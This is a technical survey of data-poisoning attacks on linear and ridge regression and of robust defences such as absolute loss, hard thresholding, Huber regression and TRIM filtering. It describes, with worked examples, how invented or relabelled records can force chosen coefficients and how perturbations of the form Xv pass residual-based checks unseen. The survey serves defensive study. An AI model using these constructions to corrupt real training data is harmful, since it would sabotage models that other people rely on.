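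A label-only attacker can't move a model's coefficients in some directions. If a feature is zero in every training record, no set of labels can give it a non-zero ridge coefficient, because the ridge coefficients are always a combination of the records' feature vectors. An attacker who can add an invented record can make that feature non-zero. The attack in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* uses this kind of freedom. It adds a record whose false label is within the normal output range, and its strength comes from the record's long feature vector in a random direction. When the data have many features, that direction is nearly orthogonal to the genuine records. If the genuine records have no component in that direction, the poisoned linear model predicts clean inputs exactly as the clean model does. The proof doesn't cover detection, and a record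 with such a long feature vector might be easy to spot.

### Gaining leverage

A record's leverage grows as its input moves away from the average. In the earlier example, 11 records have inputs 0 to 10 and labels equal to a tenth of the input. The attacker controls the record at input 10, and every label must stay between 0 and 1. The earlier formula for a line gives this record a leverage of 1/11 + 25/110, or 0.32. The table shows what happens when the attacker changes this record's label from 1 to 0 and also moves its input. The last column gives the error at the original 11 inputs, measured against the clean labels.

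| Input of the altered record | Its leverage | Fitted slope | Rise in total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (label-only attack) | 0.32 | 0.055 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.006 | 1.07 |
| 30 | 0.89 | −0.003 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 0.99 | −0.004 | 1.22 |

Moving the input to 30 makes the attack about four times as damaging. The best label-only attack on two records raises the error by 1.00, and the best on three raises it by 1.76, so altering one record's input and label does more damage than falsifying two labels but less than falsifying three. Moving the input further doesn't help, because the label can't go below 0. The line has to pass close to a distant point at height 0, which makes it nearly flat but can't tilt it steeply downwards.

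If the input must stay between 0 and 10, the attacker gains nothing by moving the record, because it is already at the end of that range. If the attacker instead controls only the record at input 5, changing its label alone raises the error by at most 0.02 and leaves the slope unchanged, while moving it to input 10 with label 0 raises the error by 0.19.

With several features, an invented record can have high leverage even when every value is within its normal range. In the earlier two-feature example, with a correlation of 0.99 and 1,000 records, values of 1 and −1 are each ordinary, but practically no genuine record combines them. Adding a record with this combination shifts the first coefficient by about 0.083r₀, whereas changing a typical genuine label by r₀ shifts it by about 0.007r₀. Changing the most influential of the 1,000 labels by r₀ shifts it by about 0.02r₀ if the features are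 normally distributed. A defender could catch the invented record by checking combinations of features, but not by checking each feature separately.

More leverage doesn't always help the attacker. If r₀ is fixed, an invented record moves a chosen coefficient furthest when h₀ = 1 (a leverage of one half). Beyond that point, the fitted line already passes close to the false label, and moving the record further out reduces the tilt needed to reach it.

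Such a record can move the coefficient at most half as far as the best label-only perturbation of 2-norm r₀, but the label-only attacker usually has to spread that perturbation over many records. In the earlier example with 10,000 records, half at input −1 and half at 1, the best invented record has an input of about 100 and shifts the slope by r₀/200. Changing one genuine label by r₀ shifts the slope by r₀/10,000, so a label-only attacker would have to change 50 labels by r₀ each to match the invented record. If the invented record's input had to stay between −1 and 1, it would shift the slope no more than changing one label by r₀ does.

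### When labels alone are enough

If label values have no limit, an attacker gains much less from altering features. Changing a single label can then move a least-squares coefficient or prediction to any value, as long as the label has nonzero weight in that coefficient or prediction. An attacker can set all d coefficients by changing d labels, provided the feature vectors of those records are linearly independent. The remaining advantage of altering features too is that the attacker needs fewer records.

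Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, proves that a single invented record can impose any linear model on an undefended learner. Let α be the coefficients the attacker wants. If the learner were at α, the honest records would pull it away with a total gradient of g = Σ(xᵢᵀα − yᵢ)xᵢ. The attacker adds a record with features −g and label −gᵀα − 1. At α, the model's prediction for this record is too high by exactly 1, so the record's own gradient is −g and the total is zero. The squared-error loss is convex, so α is now a best fit. (The published proof uses the average honest gradient where it needs the sum, which changes the record but not the conclusion.)

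In the three-point example, an attacker can change the fitted line from 2 + x to 3 − x by adding one record with input −4/3 and label 22/3. A label-only attacker needs to change at least two labels to get the same line, for example by raising the first from 1 to 4.5 and lowering the last from 3 to 2.5.

Hoang's result assumes that the attacker can give the invented record any features and label, and knows the honest data well enough to calculate g. Hoang points out that the construction fails if the features are bounded. With ridge regression, bounding the labels is enough to rule out arbitrary models, because whatever the features are, the vector of penalised coefficients can't be longer than ‖y‖/(2√λ), where y includes the false labels.

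Hoang also argues informally that, for a model with D coefficients, label-flipping attacks are √D times less harmful in high dimension than attacks that control the features. A calculation for least squares shows where such a factor comes from. Suppose the features are independent with variance one and there are many more records, n, than features. Changing a label by Δ then moves the coefficient vector by about √D·Δ/n, but in a direction mostly unrelated to the attacker's goal, so the movement towards the goal is typically only about Δ/n. An attacker who invents a feature vector of the same length can choose its direction so that all of the movement is towards the goal.

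For 100 features, the √D estimate gives an attacker who can also alter features about a tenfold advantage. But if the features are normally distributed, a label-only attacker who can choose any one of 10,000 records can reduce that advantage to a factor of about 2.5 by picking the record whose feature vector points most nearly in the right direction. The √D estimate is therefore most relevant to attackers who can't choose which labels they control.

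Even then, the estimate doesn't apply to every learner. Hoang's main theorem covers learners that use a robust average, such as the geometric median, to combine the gradients of individual records. To attack the geometric median, the poisoner can draw features from the same distribution as the honest ones and label them with the target model. Someone who already held enough genuine records could do this by changing only their labels. The theorem guarantees only that training would stay at the target model if it got there, and it requires a very large model, with about 1.7 million coefficients if 1% of the records are poisoned.

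### Why feature attacks are harder to optimise

When only the labels are free, the fitted coefficients β satisfy

XᵀXβ = Xᵀ(y + δ)

When the attacker alters only labels, the learner's optimality equations are linear in both unknowns, the coefficients β and the label changes δ. An invented record with features x₀ and label y₀ adds the term (x₀ᵀβ − y₀)x₀ to these equations. This term multiplies the unknown features by the unknown coefficients and then by the features again, so even moving a single coefficient becomes a nonconvex problem.

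*Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression* gives an exact solution for an attacker who adds one invented record to change one target coefficient. The budget limits the length of the vector (x₀, y₀) to η. A change of variables turns the objective, a ratio of two quadratics, into a single quadratic with one quadratic constraint. The new problem is still nonconvex, but its Lagrange conditions identify the global optimum. They lead to a matrix with exactly one negative and one positive eigenvalue. The eigenvector for the negative eigenvalue gives the best record for lowering the coefficient, and the eigenvector for the positive one gives the best record for raising it.

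A line through the origin, trained on inputs −1, 0 and 1 with labels equal to the inputs, has a clean slope of 1. With a budget of η = 2, the best record for lowering the slope has input 1.41 and label −1.41, which brings the slope to exactly 0. As the budget grows beyond 2, the attacker should put nearly all of the increase into the label. The best input never exceeds about 1.7, because more leverage would weaken the attack.

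The problem gets harder when the attacker also wants to keep the other coefficients unchanged. The objective becomes a ratio of two fourth-degree polynomials. The paper replaces this problem with a semidefinite relaxation, a larger convex problem whose solution can give the optimum of the original. In the paper's numerical examples, a small relaxation was enough to find the global optimum.

The paper also covers an attacker who edits the existing feature matrix by adding a rank-one matrix, the product of a column vector and a row vector. Such an edit can alter one feature throughout the dataset, change a single entry, or add or delete a record. The method optimises the two vectors alternately. It converged faster than projected gradient descent and reached better objective values, but the proof guarantees only that it reaches a critical point, which may not be the best attack.

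Attacks with many invented records are harder still. *Design of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression Using Bilevel Optimization* describes an attack meant to weaken a model's predictions in general. The method replaces the learner's problem with that problem's optimality equations and gives the resulting single-level problem to a commercial solver, which finds local optima. Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues (2025) report in *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* that this approach usually produces stronger attacks than gradient search. However, the approach optimises only numerical features and leaves categorical ones, such as a house's neighbourhood, at their starting values.

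Guedes-Ayala and colleagues add the categorical features as yes-or-no variables, with exactly one category allowed per feature. This makes the attack a mixed-integer problem with products of up to three unknowns. The commercial solver Gurobi proved an optimum only for cases with one invented record and at most two features of each type. With three invented records, its best attacks after a long run were no better than those from local optimisation of the numerical features. On problems as large as those in earlier experiments, it didn't get past its initial relaxation.

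To help the solver, Guedes-Ayala and colleagues also derive limits on the ridge coefficients. Their proof isn't valid in general, because they take the value of σ/(σ² + λ) at the smallest singular value of the clean feature matrix as the maximum, but the expression peaks at σ = √λ. If the smallest singular value is below √λ, the limits can exclude coefficients that the learner would fit.

For larger problems, they use a heuristic that alternates between optimising the numerical features in batches and switching each invented record to the categories that push its prediction furthest from its label. The batch step alone raised mean squared error by 0.01% to 7.79% over the earlier bilevel method. The largest gain was on house prices with 8% poisoning, where the error rose from 0.0133 to 0.0144. The full heuristic also beat the earlier method on both datasets they tested, but it isn't guaranteed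 to find the best attack.

The same difficulty arises with logistic regression, which predicts classes. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) rewrite the feature attack so that its only nonconvex parts are products of two bounded unknowns. On eight datasets, this gave the solver much tighter limits on the greatest possible damage, but proving that an attack was globally optimal remained difficult.

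The studies with many invented records all fix the false labels in advance and optimise only the features. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues say they could optimise the labels too, but keep them fixed to make their results comparable with earlier work.

### Does optimising the labels add anything?

The gradient search of Jagielski and colleagues can adjust both features and labels. It moves one false record at a time along the hypergradient as far as is useful, refits the model, and repeats until the attacker's objective stops improving. In their analysis, the feature step combines movement away from the current fitted line with movement further in the direction the attack has already shifted the line.

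StatP, a much faster attack, needs only the mean and covariance of the training features and the ability to query the model. It draws feature vectors from a normal distribution, rounds each value to the nearer end of its range, and gives each record whichever label, 0 or 1, does more damage. On house prices, it took about a tenth of a second, compared with 337 seconds for the gradient attack on ridge regression. The gradient attack was usually stronger, but StatP beat it by 11% on a lasso model of loan data.

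The experiments use three datasets: warfarin doses for 5,700 patients, interest rates on Lending Club loans, and the prices of 1,460 houses. The researchers used 1,400 records from each, scaled all values to between 0 and 1, and poisoned up to 20% of the training data. With 20% poisoning on the warfarin data, the gradient attack changed a lasso model's predicted dose by at least 139% for half the patients.

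Jagielski and colleagues conclude that optimising features and labels together works better than optimising features alone. The table shows the four pairs of lasso results at 20% poisoning that differ only in whether the attacker also optimises labels. All use training error as the attacker's objective.

| Dataset | Starting false label | Error, features optimised | Error, features and labels optimised |
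|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | One minus the true label | 0.027 | 0.029 |
| Loans | Farther end of the range | 0.033 | 0.032 |
| House prices | One minus the true label | 0.054 | 0.052 |
| House prices | Farther end of the range | 0.172 | 0.172 |

Optimising the labels as well as the features made almost no difference in these pairs, because a label that starts at the more damaging end of its range can't be moved to a more damaging value. The choice of starting labels still mattered a lot on the house-price data.

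Jagielski and colleagues support their conclusion with a 6.83-fold increase in error on house prices, from 0.054 to 0.369. But the stronger attack also maximised error on validation data instead of training data. Among attacks that optimised both features and labels, that change alone raised the error from 0.052 to 0.369. The published house-price comparison doesn't include a features-only attack that maximised validation error, so it can't show how much of the increase came from optimising the labels.

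*With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* presents a later attack that uses gradients to update only the features. The paper reports that this attack causes larger errors than Jagielski and colleagues' attack at the same poisoning rate. The later attack's objective includes the errors on the false records, so the search can favour records far from the regression line even if they barely move it.

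### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares a label-only attack with a feature-and-label attack under the same budget. Jagielski and colleagues start their search from records with genuine features and false labels, then change the features. Reporting the error from the starting records would have come close to that comparison, but their published tables don't include it.

A single budget for changes to both labels and features is hard to define because they have different units. A limit on the length of (x₀, y₀) treats one unit of a feature as equal to one unit of the label. If the analyst records floor area in square feet instead of square metres, the same limit allows a much smaller change in area. Scaling every variable to the range 0 to 1 removes the units, but it doesn't make a false floor area as easy to insert as a false price.

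Inventing and editing records also use up a budget differently. The length of an invented record measures the whole record, while the length of an edit measures only the change, so the two aren't really comparable. In the example with η = 2, the best invented record lowers the slope from 1 to 0. Editing the label at input 1 from 1 to −1, a change of length 2, does the same. Splitting a change of length 2 between the two end labels lowers the slope by 1.41, so the label-only attacker does better by this measure. Invented records can be far more powerful when the budget counts records.

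In some applications, features and labels can't change separately. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) studies models that predict a key's rank in a sorted list. Adding one key raises the rank of every larger key by one, so the attacker changes many honest labels by choosing a single feature value. Because the keys determine the ranks, a label-only attack has no natural meaning in this setting.

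A fair experiment could give every attacker the same number of records and the same range of labels, and vary only how much they control the features. One attacker would keep the genuine features, a second could choose any values within each feature's normal range, and a third could choose any values at all. The closest existing evidence is the earlier comparison on nonlinear learners, where Flip, which uses genuine features, did more damage than StatP, which invents them. An attacker who invents features badly can therefore do less harm than one who only falsifies labels.

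## How well do robust fitting and filtering resist altered labels?

Robust fitting methods limit how much a single record can influence a model, and filters remove records that the model fits badly. Both work better against false labels than against false features, because a false label can't raise its record's leverage.

### Why false labels are easier to resist than false features

In least squares, a record's pull on the fit grows with its residual, so a label far enough from the line can drag the line anywhere. Regression with absolute loss minimises Σ|yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ| instead. At the best fit, the records above the line balance those below it:

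Σ sᵢxᵢ = 0

Here sᵢ is 1 for a record above the fitted line, −1 for a record below it, and some number between −1 and 1 for a record on it. A label affects this condition only through which side of the line it is on, so moving it further away on the same side leaves the fit unchanged. The condition does depend on the magnitude of the features, so an attacker who can change them is not limited in this way.

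For example, least squares and absolute loss both give a slope of 1 when fitting a line through the origin to inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with labels 2, 2, 3, 5 and 4. The table shows what happens when an attacker changes only the record at input 4.

| Change to the record at input 4 | Least-squares slope | Absolute-loss slope |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Label raised from 5 to 60 | 5 | 1 |
| Label lowered from 5 to −50 | −3 | 0.8 |
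| Input raised from 4 to 12 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Input raised to 12 and label to 60 | 4.1 | 5 |

With one coefficient, minimizing absolute loss gives a slope equal to the weighted median of the ratios yᵢ/xᵢ, where each record's weight is the size of its input. Raising the label to 60 changes nothing because the record's ratio was already above 1. Lowering the label far enough moves the ratio to the other side of the median, and the median shifts to the next ratio, 0.8. Lowering the label further does not move the slope below 0.8.

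Changing the input to 12 gives the record more weight than the other four records together, whose inputs add up to 11. The line then has to pass through the altered record, so the attacker can choose any slope by choosing its label.

### The breakdown point

The breakdown point of a fitting method is the smallest share of records an attacker must alter to move the fit without limit. One record is enough for least squares, and it is also enough for absolute loss if the attacker can alter features. If the features are fixed, the breakdown point of absolute loss depends on how evenly influence is spread over the records.

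If the honest labels fit the coefficients β exactly, moving from β to β + v raises the loss on each honest record by |xᵢᵀv| and lowers it on each altered record by at most |xᵢᵀv|. So the fit stays at β if, for every direction v, the altered records account for less than half of the total Σ|xᵢᵀv|. If they account for more than half in some direction, the attacker can give them labels that match β + tv, and the fit moves away from β without limit as t grows. When the honest labels contain noise, the fit no longer recovers β exactly, but the same condition determines whether the damage has a limit.

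Applying this condition to several sets of features gives very different breakdown points.

| Features | False labels needed to break absolute loss |
|---|---|
| Intercept only, so the fit is the median label | Half |
| Inputs −1, 0 and 1, with an intercept | 1 of 3, at either end |
| Inputs 0 to 10, with an intercept | 3 of 11 |
| The 101 years of lake data, with an intercept | 26 of 101 |
| Many records with independent, normally distributed features | About 24% |

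The three-point example shows that absolute loss can do worse than least squares. When the attacker raises the last label from 3 to 4, the absolute-loss line passes through the false label, so the fitted value there rises by 1, compared with 5/6 under least squares. The unaltered middle record then has the largest residual. If the attacker raises the middle label instead, the absolute-loss line doesn't move.

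The last row comes from *Compressed Sensing with Adversarial Sparse Noise via L1 Regression* (Karmalkar and Price, 2018). When the features are normally distributed, so are the values xᵢᵀv in every direction v, and the 23.9% of values furthest from zero make up half of the sum of their absolute values. Karmalkar and Price also cite an earlier result that the threshold is lower, though still above zero, when every feature is 1 or −1.

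No method can withstand an attacker who sees the data and controls half the labels. Bhatia, Jain and Kar (2015), in *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding*, point out that such an attacker can relabel that half to fit a different model perfectly, so that the data support both models equally well. Classical methods with a breakdown point of one half exist, but according to Karmalkar and Price, all the known ones take time exponential in the number of features. Absolute loss is quick to compute, but when nobody attacks and the noise is normally distributed, it needs about 56% more records than least squares for the same accuracy.

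### What theory guarantees when few labels are false

Karmalkar and Price prove that minimizing absolute loss recovers the true coefficients exactly if fewer than 23.9% of the labels are false and the rest contain no noise. The features must be independent and normal, and the number of records must be at least a constant multiple of the number of features. Once the features are drawn, the result holds for every choice of coefficients and false labels, so it covers an attacker who sees the data and the true coefficients before choosing the false labels. If every label also contains noise, the error in the coefficients is at most a multiple of the average absolute noise.

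Hard thresholding drops the records with large residuals instead of limiting their pull. The algorithm of Bhatia and colleagues, called TORRENT, works as follows:

1. Fit least squares to all the records.
2. Calculate every record's residual, including the residuals of records dropped earlier.
3. Keep a fixed share of the records, 1 − b, choosing those with the smallest residuals.
4. Refit to the records kept, and repeat until their residuals are small enough.

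The share of records the algorithm drops, b, must be at least the share of false labels. The proof also requires that no group containing a share b of the records can outweigh the rest in any direction. This means the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX over any such group must be less than about 0.41 times the smallest eigenvalue over any group containing the remaining share. Normally distributed features meet this condition with high probability if b is below 1/65, or about 1.5%, and there are enough records. The algorithm then converges to the true coefficients when the unaltered labels contain no noise, even if the attacker has seen the features, the clean labels and the true model. With noise, the error bound is a constant times the root-mean-square noise, so the bound doesn't shrink as the data grow.

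In experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, the algorithm worked with far more than 1.5% of labels corrupted. With 50,000 features and about 40% of labels corrupted, one variant was over 20 times faster than the best solver for a competing method based on absolute values. In tests with few non-zero coefficients, another variant recovered the model with 70% of labels corrupted. But the researchers chose both the corrupted records and the size of each error at random. An attacker who sees the data can defeat any method by altering half the labels, so the 70% result can't hold against such an attacker.

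Huber regression combines the two losses, squaring small residuals and penalizing large ones linearly, as absolute loss does. It is equivalent to giving every label its own correction θᵢ, fitting least squares to the corrected labels, and adding a penalty on Σ|θᵢ|. This suits defense against label-only attacks because most corrections are exactly zero, while a grossly false label gets a large one.

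Dalalyan and Thompson (2019), in *Outlier-robust estimation of a sparse linear model using ℓ1-penalized Huber's M-estimator*, study this method with an additional lasso penalty on the coefficients. Let k be the number of false labels, s the number of non-zero coefficients and σ the standard deviation of the noise. For normal features, which may be correlated, the error in the coefficients is at most a constant times

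σ[√(s log d / n) + k log n / n]

The first term is the ordinary uncertainty, and the second is the attacker's contribution. In the best earlier bound for this estimator, the second term was about σ√(k/n). With 100 false labels among 10,000, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the second term falls from 0.1σ to 0.01σ. It stays below the first as long as k is less than about √(sn), which is 500 labels if 25 coefficients are non-zero. The proof doesn't restrict how the attacker chooses the false labels.

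These figures describe how the error grows, not how large it is. Dalalyan and Thompson call their constants "too large for being of any practical relevance". In their simulation, with 1,000 records and up to 25% false labels, the root-mean-square error rose linearly with the share of false labels, as the theory predicts. The simulation didn't test the worst case, because every false label had the same fixed error.

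| Method | Features | Share of false labels | Error in the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute loss (Karmalkar and Price) | Independent and normal | Below 23.9% | None without noise; otherwise a multiple of the average noise |
| Hard thresholding (Bhatia and colleagues) | Normal, or any that meet the eigenvalue condition | Below 1.5% for normal features | None without noise; otherwise a multiple of the noise |
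| Penalised Huber (Dalalyan and Thompson) | Normal, possibly correlated | Below a small constant divided by log n | Falls as n grows if the share of false labels also falls |

All three guarantees hold even if the attacker sees the data. Results that tolerate more false labels assume a weaker attacker. Bhatia and colleagues describe earlier proofs of exact recovery with almost every label corrupted, but these require the attacker to choose the errors without seeing the features or the true model. *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* (Suggala, Bhatia and colleagues, 2019) also gives a method that estimates the coefficients consistently when nearly all labels are corrupted. The argument about relabelling half the data implies that this result must also exclude an attacker who can choose labels freely after seeing everything.

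The guarantees also depend on most labels being unchanged. If the attacker adds Xv to the labels, the coefficients estimated by absolute loss, hard thresholding and unpenalised Huber regression all shift by exactly v. The 2-norm attack on the lake data does this, so it removes the warming trend from these methods' fits as completely as from the least-squares fit.

### How the guarantees weaken when features are false too

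The proofs above assume that the features are spread out in a particular way, which an attacker who controls features can prevent. Dalalyan and Thompson sketch a weaker result for this case, in which the analyst first discards every record with an unusually large feature value. The attacker's contribution grows from about σk/n to about σk^1.5/n. With 100 false records among 10,000, that is 0.1σ instead of 0.01σ. The number of false records must also stay below roughly √n, while the label-only result allows a nearly constant share of n. Dalalyan and Thompson think a more careful analysis could improve the sketched result, so it may overstate the damage. They also note that methods designed for false features achieve better rates.

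Chen, Caramanis and Mannor designed a robust regression method in 2013 that replaces the inner products in regression with trimmed versions that leave out the largest terms. Bhatia and colleagues report that its error bound is proportional to the share of false records times the square root of the number of features. With 100 features, the bound therefore becomes meaningless once about 10% of the records are false. Even with unlimited data, the method is not guaranteed to recover the true coefficients exactly.

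### Filtering by residuals

Jagielski and colleagues developed a filter called TRIM, which is very similar to hard thresholding. The analyst must say how many records are honest. TRIM fits the model to a random subset of that size, selects the same number of records with the smallest residuals, and refits to those. It repeats the last two steps until the loss stops falling. Unlike basic TORRENT, it also works with ridge, lasso and elastic-net penalties.

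TRIM searches for the subset of records and the model that together give the smallest loss. Jagielski and colleagues prove a guarantee for the best possible answer. If the training set has n honest records and αn false ones, an unpenalised model's mean squared error on some group of (1 − α)n honest records is at most 1/(1 − α) times the clean model's error on all the honest records. This is because the best subset has no more total error than the honest records have under the clean model, and at least (1 − α)n of its n records must be honest. If false records make up 20% of the training set, α is 0.25 and the factor is 1.33.

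This result holds for any features and any attacker, but it does not cover the other αn honest records, on which the model's errors could be large. It also applies only to the best subset, which TRIM may not find.

A filter can settle on the wrong subset of records, as shown by the 11 records with inputs 0 to 10 and labels equal to a tenth of the input. The attacker lowers the labels at the highest inputs to 0, which is the most damaging attack on least squares for that number of labels. The filter in the table is given the number of false labels and starts by fitting all the records.

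| Labels lowered to 0 | Least-squares slope | Absolute-loss slope | Slope after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Inputs 9 and 10 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Inputs 8, 9 and 10 | 0 | −0.025 | −0.02 or −0.03 |

With three false labels, the first fit is a flat line at about 0.25. The correctly labeled records at inputs 6 and 7 have the largest residuals, so the filter drops them. It ends up keeping all three false labels and excluding three correctly labeled records (which three depends on how it breaks a tie). The correct subset has zero error, so searching every subset would have found it. Starting from several random subsets and keeping the result with the lowest loss makes this failure less likely.

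*With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* criticises TRIM's running time, which it says can be exponential in the worst case. Jagielski and colleagues prove only that TRIM takes no more rounds than there are subsets, but in their experiments it never needed more than a few dozen, and it took an average of 0.02 seconds on the house-price data. *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* proposes an alternative, Proda, which samples many random groups of records and compares their errors, assuming that at least one group is clean. Clean groups become rarer as group size increases. If 20% of records are false, about 1 in 87 random groups of 20 records is clean, but only about 1 in 70,000 groups of 50.

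### Estimating how many labels are false

TRIM's main practical weakness is that it needs to be told how many records are false, which an analyst rarely knows. Müller and colleagues applied it to three datasets with 4% false records and varied the assumed share. False records stayed in the training data when the assumed share was too low. When it was too high, TRIM removed genuine records, which also raised the error on new data.

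Their own filter, iTrim, estimates the share from the training loss:

1. Choose a maximum share and divide the range from zero to that maximum into equal steps.
2. Run TRIM at each step and record the training loss on the remaining data.
3. Pick the first step at which the loss falls by less than a threshold compared with the step before.
4. Return the data that TRIM cleaned at that step.

The loss should drop steeply while TRIM is still removing false records and level off once it starts removing clean ones. On the warfarin data with 4% false records, the loss leveled off once 4% of the records had been removed. Müller and colleagues used a threshold of 0.001 for data scaled between 0 and 1, and found that values from 0.0001 to 0.05 worked about equally well. As published, the rule can't choose a share of zero, because the first step has no earlier step to compare with. With the experiments'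 settings of six candidate shares and a maximum of 14%, iTrim therefore removes almost 3% of the records even from clean data.

In the warfarin test with 2% false records, iTrim undid nearly all the damage from the Flip attack, which moves labels to the far end of their range. The median error of the seven learners fell from 11.07 to 8.51, compared with 8.49 on clean data. iTrim worked least well for support vector regression, whose error fell from 12.52 to 11.19, compared with 10.85 on clean data.

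iTrim consistently did better than TRIM across all 26 datasets, but the comparison favours iTrim because Müller and colleagues configured TRIM to assume 14% false records when the true share was never above 10%. Flip is also an easy attack for both filters, because its extreme labels tend to produce large residuals and the sharp drop in loss that iTrim uses to detect poisoning.

### Repairing labels from a few trusted records

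DUTI, a repair method by Zhang, Zhu and Wright, uses a few records that an expert has checked, which the filters don't have. It finds small changes to the training labels that make the retrained model agree with the checked records, then sends the expert the records whose labels it changed as suspects. It assumes the features are correct, so it suits label-only attacks.

The smallest correction doesn't always identify the false label. In the five-record example, an attacker changes the label at input 4 from 5 to 60, which raises the least-squares slope from 1 to 5. If an expert then confirms that the correct prediction at input 2 is 2, the correction with the smallest 1-norm lowers the label at input 5 by 44, because that label has the most influence on the slope. Lowering the false label instead would take a correction of 55.

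The analyst can settle the question by also requiring the corrected labels to lie close to the retrained line. Correcting the false label leaves no residual larger than 1, while correcting the label at input 5 leaves residuals of 56 and −45. Trusted records can also help when more than half the labels are false. If two groups of records each fit a different model perfectly, the analyst can use a few trusted records to tell which model is right.

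### Do robust methods fail against deliberate poisoning?

Jagielski and colleagues write that methods from robust statistics withstand noise but "perform poorly on adversarially-poisoned data". The theorems above seem to contradict this, since they give worst-case guarantees for absolute loss and Huber regression.

Their experiments compared TRIM with four existing defences against their strongest gradient attacks:

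- Huber regression, with the best of five thresholds
- RANSAC, which fits random subsets and rejects a fit if too many records lie far from it
- RONI, which removes records that make a model worse on a small validation sample
- the trimmed inner-product method of Chen, Caramanis and Mannor

On ridge regression, the attack raised the mean squared error on house prices to about 60 times its clean value. Jagielski and colleagues report that Huber regression made the error 3.28 times worse than with no defence, and that RONI made it 18% worse. RANSAC reduced the error but left it 4.66 times as large as on clean data. The method of Chen and co-authors was so erratic that Jagielski and colleagues left it out of their graphs. TRIM kept the error within 1% of the clean value, though it had the advantage of being given the number of false records.

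The most important difference between these experiments and the theorems is that the attack in the experiments invents whole records, including the features, so it can choose their leverage and the direction in which they pull the fit. Huber regression limits the effect of a residual but not of a feature vector, and Dalalyan and Thompson's guarantee covers only false labels. The warfarin results support this explanation, since Flip keeps genuine features and barely raised Huber regression's error.

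The data also fall outside the theorems' other assumptions. The house-price model has 275 features, many of them yes-or-no codes for categories, and only about 467 honest training records. The Huber guarantee requires normally distributed features, and k log n must be less than a small fraction of n, where k is the number of false records and n is the total. With 20% poisoning, k is about 117 and n is about 584, so k log n is about 745, which is larger than n. The guarantee wouldn't have applied even if the attacker had altered only labels.

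Jagielski and colleagues object that earlier guarantees rest on assumptions that real data rarely meet. Liu, Li and colleagues (2017) raise the same objection in *Robust Linear Regression Against Training Data Poisoning* and replace the usual conditions with the assumption that a low-rank matrix approximates the features well. TRIM's theorem avoids such assumptions, but only because it describes a best subset that the algorithm may not find.

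The experiments show that Huber regression and RANSAC can fail against an attacker who also chooses features, but not that they fail against false labels alone. The warfarin result doesn't prove that they succeed, because it involves only 2% false records and an attack that wasn't designed to evade the defence. Security research also draws on robust statistics. TRIM adapts trimmed losses from that field, and Bhatia and colleagues trace the idea of rejecting equations with large errors back to Legendre in 1805.

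### When people report their own labels

Absolute loss also gives people no reason to falsify labels if each person controls one label and cares only about the prediction for their own record. Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia show this in *Incentive Compatible Regression Learning*, a study of people who supply labels and want accurate predictions for themselves.

Suppose the person at input 4 in the five-record example reports their true label, 5, and gets a prediction of 4. Under least squares, overstating the label by about 3.4 raises the prediction to 5. Under absolute loss, overstating it changes nothing, because the label is already above the line. Reporting a value below the line lowers the prediction to 3.2, which is further from their true label.

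The same reasoning works for any number of features. A person whose prediction is too low can't raise it by reporting a higher label, since the label stays on the same side of the fit. Reporting a lower label doesn't help either, because lowering a label never raises the fitted value at that record. The same argument applies in reverse to someone whose prediction is too high. If several fits have the same loss, the analyst needs a fixed rule for choosing between them, such as taking the smallest coefficients. A ridge or lasso penalty doesn't restore the incentive to lie, provided the analyst fixes its strength in advance.

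The result no longer holds when one person or organisation supplies several labels. Suppose five patients have the same features, so the absolute-loss prediction for all of them is the median label. One hospital holds records with true labels 1, 1 and 0, and another holds two records with true label 0. If both report honestly, the prediction is 0, and the first hospital's errors add up to 2. If the first hospital reports its third label as 1, the prediction becomes 1, and its errors against the true labels add up to 1. A hospital that wants accurate predictions for its own patients therefore has a reason to falsify a label.

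## Which altered labels do residual checks miss?

Most filters search for false labels among the records with large residuals, so they miss false labels that the fitted model follows closely. Residuals can still reveal errors that a check on each variable's range would miss. *Cellwise Outliers* (Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2026) describes two suspicious values in data on 297 cars. One car had a recorded time of zero seconds to reach 60 miles per hour, which is obviously wrong on its own. The recorded width of a Fiat 500 Abarth was within the normal range and looked too small only in light of the car's other features.

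### What the fit absorbs and what it leaves

When the learner trains on y + δ, the fitted values of least squares change by Hδ and the residuals change by (I − H)δ, where H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ. The two parts add up to δ and are at right angles, so

‖δ‖² = ‖Hδ‖² + ‖(I − H)δ‖²

Only the first part, Hδ, changes the fitted model. The coefficients shift by Aδ, and AH = A, so the part left in the residuals, (I − H)δ, changes no coefficient or prediction. An attacker with a limit on the perturbation's 2-norm gains nothing by including it. The smallest targeted attack in 2-norm is a multiple of X(XᵀX)⁻¹c. This is a combination of the columns of X, which H leaves unchanged, so the attack does not change the residuals.

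Any perturbation of the form Xv likewise shifts the coefficients by exactly v and leaves every residual unchanged. Standard errors also stay the same, as does any other diagnostic that depends only on the residuals and features. The share of the labels' variation that the model explains can change. In the attack that hides the warming of Lake Mendota, it falls from about 4% to zero, but a weak relationship isn't suspicious in itself.

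No test that uses only the training set can detect that Xv was added to the labels. If the honest labels are Xβ plus noise, the poisoned labels are X(β + v) plus the same noise, which is exactly what honest labels would look like if the true coefficients were β + v.

Changing the fitting method would not help residual checks detect an attack that adds Xv to the labels. Mizera and Müller (1999), in *Breakdown Points and Variation Exponents of Robust M-Estimators in Linear Models*, call a method regression equivariant if adding Xv to the labels always adds v to the fitted coefficients. The residuals of such a method don't change. Every method that only minimises a sum of losses on the residuals has this property, including absolute loss and unpenalised Huber regression. Ridge regression does not, so the attack adds λX(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹v to its residuals. But honest data with true coefficients β +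 v would leave the same residuals, so they aren't evidence of an attack.

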